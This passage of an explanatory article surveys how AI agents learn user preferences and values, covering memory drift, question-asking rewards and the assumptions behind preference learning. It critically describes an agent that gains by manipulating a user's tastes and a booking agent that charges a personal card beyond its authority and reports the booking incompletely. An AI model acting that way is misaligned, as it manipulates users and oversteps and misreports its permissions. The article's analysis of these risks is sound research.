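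These figures don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use, because a language model invented the memories and tasks, and the researchers had it revise each case up to four times to make the effect as strong as possible. But the effect didn't depend entirely on memories that matched the task's wording. When the researchers paired the memories with other tasks that shared no key words with them, 85% of the effect remained in one model and 41% in another.

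Memory software can make the problem worse. When given the same memories, three widely used memory systems often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. "Skims novels at bedtime" might become "prefers quick checks". PAHF also condenses and merges its notes, so it could lose context in a similar way, though nobody has tested it on these cases.

Neither defence fully solved the problem. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate from 50% to 33%. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from MemDrift, where the line between personal and professional was clear. In a harder test, the filter kept only 61% of relevant memories and let through about 10% of irrelevant ones. One memory relevant to planning meals was that the user followed the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which implies vegetarianism. An agent that makes this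 connection is using the value as intended, but the same kind of leap can lead an agent to connect novels to a product catalogue without good reason.

Storing values instead of preferences would require agents to infer more. The web agents in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* did 14 everyday tasks on copies of real websites. An agent that preferred to save money searched for "discount headphones", applied a price filter and chose a pair. An agent told that its user valued tradition had to work out what that meant for choosing a coffee shop, and looked for family-owned or long-established ones. Agents with values generally compared more options, but they also had more room for poor justifications, such as one agent's reasoning that organic milk was innovative.

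Website features could shorten this reasoning. When the sites displayed discount and bestseller badges, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with a value, compared with 5.9 on tasks without badges. Agents without any value or preference tended to choose cheap or popular options, so an empty memory doesn't make an agent neutral. The users were only descriptions in a prompt, and the analysis left out the roughly one-quarter of runs that never reached the final page.

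### Training agents to ask well

PAHF's designers decided when it should ask and limited it to one question per task. Users differ in how many questions they will tolerate and in what form. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adapt to these differences. They defined 20 preferences about questions and used 12 in training. Some users wanted no questions, some would answer only at the beginning, and others wanted multiple-choice questions or expected the agent to try the task first. The eight preferences kept for testing were more unusual, such as wanting questions in Italian or with a joke.

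The agent received a reward for completing the task, adjusted for how it asked questions. It gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would make them do extra work, such as inspecting the code. It also gained 0.05 for following the user's preference about questions and lost points for ignoring it.

In the main test, the model had to use a vague description of a fault to find which parts of a program needed changing. The first column of the table scores how well it found them. The second gives the percentage of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. The third gives the percentage of sessions in which the model followed the user's preference, counting only those where it asked questions.

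| Model | Finding the right code | Little effort for the user | Followed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| The same model, rewarded only for the task | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| The same model, with all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding the model only for the task made it better at finding code but worse at respecting users' preferences. With all three rewards, it did almost as well on the task and was much more considerate of users. It also learned to ask questions in nearly every session when the request was vague, but seldom when it was precise.

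Language models played the users in training and in this test, but Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience, who rated the trained model 3.75 overall, against 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved more of the problems (85%, against 71% for the trained model). The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number was about right 79% of the time. But some complained of generic or repeated questions, and the model asked people more high-effort questions than the other two did. High-effort questions had almost disappeared in training, so the simulated users were evidently a poor guide to what real people find tiring.

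This training ends before the agent interacts with its user, so it isn't online learning. It could complement a memory like PAHF's, which would record how each person likes to be asked.

### Questions and interruptions in deployed agents

Anthropic reports that, in Claude Code's logs, users with about 10 earlier sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Experienced users also enable automatic approval more often, and they seem to move from checking each action beforehand to correcting the agent while it works. PAHF's results suggest that such corrections could help an agent notice changed preferences, if users keep watching.

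Most interruptions weren't about preferences. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through a task. We can infer little from that figure about tastes that change between sessions, which a long-term memory has to handle. Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

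Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The settings that MemDrift's memories distorted mostly concern how to do a task, where users are least likely to notice and correct a mistake.

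## What the systems assume about people and agents, and whether it holds

The systems described so far learn different things from different kinds of answers, but their designers make many of the same assumptions about the people who answer.

| System | What it learns | Feedback | Who starts the exchange | What the designers fix | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-ARTUE, Powell and colleagues | Which goal to pursue, and its intensity | Named goals, confirmed rules, criticism | Agent, or expert after a run | Types of goal | Programs |
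| ActorSim, Brameld and colleagues | Rules for forming and ranking goals | Corrections with a reason | Trainer | Types of goal, and properties a rule can mention | A human trainer |
| Scouts, Yuan and colleagues | Weights on four goals | Acceptance or rejection | Agent | The four goals | 135 students with assigned weights |
| Recommender, Bhat and colleagues | Weight on health against time | Choices and trust ratings | Agent | The two objectives | 12 to 30 students per experiment |
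| Goal alignment, Mechergui and Sreedharan | Unstated parts of a goal | A suggested plan, then yes or no | Person, then agent | The facts a goal can contain | Programs |
| AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues | Which block belongs where | Building and breaking blocks | Person | The range of possible houses | Programs in training, 16 people in the final test |
| Orchard system, Blair and colleagues | One person's meaning of a value | Comments on clips, answers | Agent | The value's name and the stock of clips | 30 people in two studies |
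| Clustering, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Shared meanings, and weights for each cluster | Comparisons | Agent | The list of values | Programs |
| PAHF, Liang and colleagues | Notes on preferences | Answers and corrections | Both | One question per task | Programs |

People took part in five of these nine projects. In two of the five, the researchers assigned people's goals, giving the commanders value weights and the Minecraft players a blueprint. Most of the evidence about people's own priorities therefore comes from the recommender and the orchard system.

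The rest of the field has the same weakness. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and found that most evaluations relied on simulations or proofs. A few studies involved people in order to model what users value. Only two had people examine a system or work with it to assess whether it was aligned with them. We therefore have to check each system's assumptions against what other research has found about people.

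### The right answer is among those the agent considers

The scouts could consider only four goals. Some people in the orchard study judged respect by seven features, and an agent limited to any four of those could not have represented their judgments, however many questions it asked.

The agent's vocabulary can impose a similar limit. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the person and the robot describe the world with the same set of facts, though they expect other methods could relax this assumption. If the robot has no fact describing the quality of tea leaves, it can't ask whether good leaves matter.

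A missing hypothesis can make an agent either falsely certain or permanently undecided. The ship's agent considers only whether the operator puts the crew first (A) or punctuality first (B). An operator who actually cares about the price of fuel in the harbour will accept ten proposals to shelter if fuel stays cheap, and the agent will become more than 99.99% sure of A. If fuel is cheap only half the time, the operator will accept five and reject five. These answers cancel out and leave the agent's probability of A at 0.5, so it may keep asking questions that can't settle the matter.

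The agent can detect the second problem by checking whether its hypotheses predict the answers better than chance. With β = 1, A and B each give that particular series of ten answers a probability of about 0.0003, while random answering gives it about 0.001. The agent should conclude that something is missing from its list of hypotheses and ask an open question, such as why the operator refused.

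This check would not catch the ten acceptances, because they fit A very well. The best remedy in that case is to ask for a reason occasionally, even when the person agrees. ActorSim's trainer gives a reason with every correction, but a system that receives only "yes" gets no corrections, and so no reasons that could reveal its mistake.

### People usually choose what is better for them

The scouts, the recommender, the goal alignment algorithm and the clustering algorithm all use versions of the noisy-rational model. The Minecraft recordings are evidence against it, since Laidlaw and colleagues predicted people's actions far better by imitating them than by assuming they maximised reward.

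One possible reason is that people often satisfice, or settle for a good enough option without looking for the best one. Bhat and colleagues expect satisficing to complicate their approach once teammates can choose from more than two actions.

Satisficing can mislead an agent badly. A person might accept any plan worth at least 5, and so accept a plan worth 6 when another is worth 9. With β = 1, the noisy-rational model gives someone with these values a probability of only 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, of accepting. It gives 0.95 to someone for whom the proposed plan is better than the alternative by 3. One acceptance therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong values over the right ones by about 20. The agent would quickly infer that the person strongly prefers its mediocre plans, and propose more of them.

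The model also treats each choice as separate evidence. McKinlay and colleagues cite research suggesting that people making moral judgements reuse the rule that has served them best in similar situations, so ten choices may all reflect a single rule.

Designers can reduce these errors by having the agent show the alternative, so that the person compares two plans instead of approving one. They can also fit the model to recordings of real people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. Asking for reasons helps too. In a 2022 study that McKinlay and colleagues describe, a system estimated people's value rankings better when it combined their choices with their stated motivations, though only slightly better than with the motivations alone. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that the values people cite may differ from those that drive their choices, so stated reasons need checking as well.

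The noisy-rational model may still be good enough for simple decisions. The recommender used it to learn one weight from choices between two actions, which made its advice more acceptable to students.

### People have settled preferences

McKinlay and colleagues distinguish changes in values by speed. A care robot may need different priorities for a patient and for a relative in the next room, so the relevant values can change between two decisions. A person's own values may change more slowly, as when a social media user who wanted entertainment decides to protect their mental health instead. The values of whole societies change over generations. People still understand honour as a value but no longer expect men to defend it in duels.

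People's views also seem more settled on some subjects than on others, since participants appeared surer about the driving dilemmas than about what they meant by respect.

*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on how people and agents should work together, gives an example of how an agent can mistake a passing preference for a lasting one. A traveller near LaGuardia airport in New York tells a booking agent that the more distant JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent stores this as a rule, and the traveller accepts it on several later trips. The rule may then stay in place even when a short journey to the airport matters more than the money.

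The standard way of updating beliefs makes such mistakes hard to undo, because old answers count as much as new ones. In the ship example, each answer adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds of A or subtracts 1 from it. If the operator accepts 20 proposals and then changes priorities, they have to refuse 21 before the agent favours B. A simple remedy is to discount old evidence:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \lambda L_{\text{old}} + e$$

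Here L is the logarithm of the odds, e is 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, and λ sets how much the agent retains. With λ at 0.9, six rejections are enough. But a few careless answers also distort the estimate more, and the agent still can't tell a change of mind from a change of circumstances.

The agent can only find that out by asking. Long and Chilton propose that agents store preferences where users can edit them, and check whether an old choice should still apply. The booking agent could ask whether to keep the $100 rule for future trips. Long and Chilton haven't tested their proposal, but Bhat and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars kept adapting to their changing preferences.

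### The agent does not change what people want

The evidence against this assumption is stronger. The chatbot experiments showed that a conversation can briefly shift people's values even when the chatbot is told to stay neutral, and that deliberate steering can have lasting effects.

An agent can also influence people through the options it offers. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, the company's payment account is unavailable, so a traveller lets the agent use their personal card once. The agent suggests the card again for the next trip, and the traveller accepts because it is convenient. Soon the traveller is routinely paying up front and claiming the money back. An agent that learned from these acceptances would conclude that the traveller prefers to pay personally, although its own suggestions had created the habit.

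An agent that plans ahead may even have an incentive to change people. Suppose a user accepts 70% of proposals that suit their current tastes. The agent could instead spend ten exchanges promoting something easier to provide. The user accepts only 40% of these proposals at first but comes to like them, and then accepts 95%. Over 100 exchanges, the two strategies produce the following results:

| Strategy | First 10 exchanges | Next 90 exchanges | Total acceptances |
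|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the user's current tastes | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Change the user's tastes | 4 | 85.5 | 89.5 |

An agent that maximised total acceptances would change the user. If it learned by trial and error, it could find this strategy without any explicit model of the user's tastes.

The recommender plans ahead, but in its model only the teammate's trust can change. It treats the weight on health as fixed, so it can't plan to change that weight. An agent that considered only the next exchange would also have no incentive to manipulate, since 70% is better than 40%. This short-sightedness makes some agents undervalue questions, but it is an advantage here, though it doesn't prevent accidental influence.

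Another option is to judge every outcome by the user's original preferences. This removes the agent's incentive to change them, but it also penalises the agent for respecting a change the user made for good reasons. The agent would keep showing the social media user entertainment after they had decided to cut down. Judging outcomes by the user's latest preferences instead rewards successful manipulation. No formula can therefore settle which kinds of influence are acceptable.

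The most useful precautions are to avoid rewarding an agent for future approval and to measure people's values separately from the conversation, as Rahman and colleagues suggest. McKinlay and colleagues found many warnings about agents' influence on values in the papers they reviewed, including a concern that people who rely on such agents for a long time may lose some of their moral skill.

### People keep answering

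The work of answering an agent can be easy to miss in experiments. In Bhat and colleagues' studies, each student gave 120 trust ratings over three missions, and the mission clock stopped for each rating. A soldier on a real mission would have to answer while the mission continued.

Theoretical guarantees can demand even more. Liang and colleagues prove that an agent can keep mistakes on ambiguous requests very low if the number of questions it may ask about each one grows with the logarithm of the total number of requests, T. For questions with m possible answers, they suggest

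$$k = \lceil \log_m T \rceil$$

With 1,000 requests and three possible answers, k is 7. If 30% of the requests are ambiguous, the agent may ask up to 2,100 questions. In its experiments, PAHF asked at most one question per task, so its results don't show whether people would tolerate this many.

An agent can't always detect when people stop answering. If they turn on automatic approval, as many Claude Code users do, an agent that treats every approval as agreement becomes more certain as they pay less attention.

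The experts who used ripple-down rules did keep teaching their systems, but a household robot's owner may have less patience.

The best remedy is to ask only when the answer could change a decision that matters, and to treat automatic approval as no evidence. Users can also say where they don't want questions. Long and Chilton imagine, for example, an instruction to book any flight under $400 without asking, which leaves the traveller's attention for expensive flights. McKinlay and colleagues consider it an open question how often an agent should check that such an instruction still applies, and note that frequent checks raise concerns about privacy and mental effort.

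### The agent can tell when it is unsure

An agent can save its questions for difficult cases only if it can tell which cases are difficult. The programming agents that Ruan and colleagues studied seldom recognised and adapted to faulty instructions, and the version of PAHF that relied on questions kept using outdated notes.

This failure also limits the theory's guarantee about questions. Liang and colleagues call a request ambiguous if the best decision the agent could make with everything it knows would still have at least a set probability of being wrong. If the agent's information makes an outdated preference look certain, the request doesn't count as ambiguous, so the guarantee excludes cases in which the agent is confidently wrong.

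An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the choices it considers 90% likely to be right should be right. The orchard system's rule for when to stop asking relies on good calibration, but Blair and colleagues did not report the system's calibration.

An agent could test its calibration by asking about a random sample of the decisions it feels sure about. Checking one in 20 would add about five questions per 100 decisions and reveal an outdated preference after 20 relevant decisions on average. Checking one in five would shorten the average delay to five decisions but add 20 questions per 100. The right rate depends on how much harm a mistake could do before the next check. The agent could also use the answers to adjust its general level of confidence. If it was 95% sure of each of 40 choices but users confirmed only 30, it would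 lower its confidence and ask more often.

A well-calibrated agent may still not know what it is allowed to do. Long and Chilton argue that an agent's decision to act or ask should depend on its authority as well as its uncertainty. They describe a booking agent that finds the company account has expired, charges the traveller's personal card and reports only that it has booked the flight. The agent may have been right about which flight the traveller wanted, but its permission to book the flight did not include permission to choose who paid.

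### Alignment as a continuing process

Any of these assumptions can fail after an agent starts work, so a good result on the first day doesn't guarantee good behaviour later. McKinlay and colleagues therefore define value alignment as a continuing process between people and agents. In one part, people and agents work out which values matter and turn them into decisions. In the other, they look for misalignment and correct it. McKinlay and colleagues call this second part calibration, using the word in a broader sense than matching confidence to accuracy. If a correction reveals an overlooked value or group of people, the process returns to the first part.

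In their review, McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers had neglected calibration. One person coded the papers, and the search covered only English-language work in computer science. It also ended before most of the research on language-model agents with memories was published, so researchers may now pay more attention to correction than the review suggests.

Long and Chilton turn the same view into five principles for designing agents. They take the first three from an earlier framework and add two that cover repeated use:

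| Principle | Question | What the booking agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Do the person and the agent understand the goal in the same way? | Propose a price limit and departure times for "affordable and convenient" |
| Process | When should the agent act, ask, defer or pause? | Ask before charging a personal card |
| Evaluation | How can the person judge the result? | Report that the flight costs $350 but arrives 30 minutes too late |
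| Adaptation | What should the agent remember? | Ask whether the $100 rule still applies |
| Recalibration | How should the person adjust their trust and expectations? | Explain that it has not saved the airport preference |

Most of the systems in the first table focus on what the agent learns about the person. The last principle concerns what the person learns about the agent, which also affects the evidence the agent receives. A traveller who wrongly believes the agent has saved a preference may not mention it again, and the agent may then take their silence to mean they don't care. Long and Chilton illustrate the principles with examples but report no experiment, so they don't show how much following the principles would improve an agent.

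### The case for fixing some values

McKinlay and colleagues want alignment to continue throughout an agent's life, but they don't want agents to learn everything from the people they serve. They warn that an agent whose only value was to satisfy those people would be flexible but unpredictable. They consider it safer for designers to give an agent clear values for its task and methods for applying them in different situations. Other people could then predict and audit its behaviour more easily.

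The weaknesses of learning from answers strengthen the argument for fixed values. A fixed rule against charging a personal card without permission holds even if the traveller does not read every request, and repeated acceptance does not weaken it. Fixed values can also protect people the system never asks. The orchard system asks one person what respect means, but the answer also affects the neighbours.

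There are also good reasons not to fix too much in advance. McKinlay and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate all the situations an agent will meet, and rules often conflict in new ones. Designers may build in their own cultural biases, or values that become outdated while the system is too deeply embedded to replace. McKinlay and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which agents that served people's underlying preferences did better than strictly obedient ones when people gave imperfect orders. This works only if the agent has identified those preferences correctly.

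It is reasonable to set fixed limits where a mistake would be irreversible, harm other people or expand the agent's authority, and to let the agent learn where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. An agent can learn which drink somebody likes by getting it wrong once, but a drone ship shouldn't learn by trial and error that it must not abandon a sailor in sight.

Even fixed values need interpretation, since a value such as respect has many definitions. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that agents could recognise ethical dilemmas and hand them to people, who would keep control over moral decisions. But an agent that is confidently wrong may not recognise a dilemma, so designers also need to specify some situations in which it must stop and ask, no matter how sure it is.
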